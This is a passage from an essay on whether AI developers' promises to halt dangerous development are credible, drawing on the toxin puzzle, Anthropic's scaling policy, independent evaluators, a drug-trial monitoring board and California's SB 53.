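Most developers have a better reason for stopping than someone has for drinking a toxin, because halting a dangerous project might prevent a catastrophe. A developer that fully accepts the race argument no longer has that reason. If a rival will build the technology anyway, and would be no more careful, danger is no reason to halt, so a developer that reaches its threshold has no more reason to stop than the other person has to drink. A company that uses the race argument to justify building can't expect people to believe it will stop at a certain level of danger unless it has given itself some other reason to stop.

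In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes Anthropic's new policy as a move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged to be freed. Anthropic was never bound in that way, because it could always revise its policy. The narrower promises that remain, to delay when rivals are well behind or equally careful, are easier to believe because Anthropic would give up less by keeping them. GovAI also thinks it is better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments that a company won't follow.

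Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person could drink the toxin. Gauthier thought so, because someone who makes the plan and carries it out ends up better off than someone who never made it. Michael Bratman replied that a sensible planner also considers how the choice will look afterwards, and a person who is ill and already has the money would wish they hadn't drunk it. By Bratman's test, a developer should keep its promise if it would later be glad it had stopped. It might well be glad if other companies had followed, or if the danger had turned out to be real.

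Westover concludes that a company gives much better evidence that it is serious by pausing now, at some sacrifice, than by promising to pause when things become dangerous. A pause at an unknown future date might also take governments by surprise and leave them too little time to negotiate.

### Evaluators, laws and smaller steps

Developers can arrange a penalty for breaking their promise, which Kavka forbade. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would make a broken promise harder to hide. Outsiders who review Anthropic's risk reports may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there, and they may publish their disagreements. Published disagreements can embarrass the company, but the reviewers cannot stop it from going ahead, because its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally make the final decision, and the review may come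 after it.

Medical researchers have given outsiders a stronger role. In many drug trials, an independent board compares interim results with limits chosen in advance and can recommend that the trial end. In 1989 the board of a large American trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats found that 56 of 730 patients taking either of two drugs had died, against 22 of 725 taking a placebo, and the researchers stopped giving patients those two drugs. Doctors had been prescribing them widely in the belief that they saved lives. The arrangement worked because the harm appeared one patient at a time and a company that ignored such a board would have had to answer to regulators. AI evaluators might not get such gradual evidence, but governments could give them the same backing.

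The law has begun to bind companies to their safety frameworks, though weakly. GovAI notes that these frameworks have served as a basis for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may rewrite it if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which would hardly affect a company's decision when halting costs billions. A law like the one Amodei wants, which would let a regulator block a training run, would be much more effective because the company would no longer be choosing whether to comply. The regulator could still give way to pressure, especially in a government that believes it is in a race.

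Developers could also make promises that are easier to keep. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add thresholds for automated research that are earlier or more measurable and that trigger less demanding precautions. A company that would never halt for a year may well halt for two weeks, as OpenAI did in the summer. If OpenAI had promised that pause in advance, named the finding that would cause it, and let outsiders confirm both the finding and the pause, people would have more reason to believe a promise to stop for longer.
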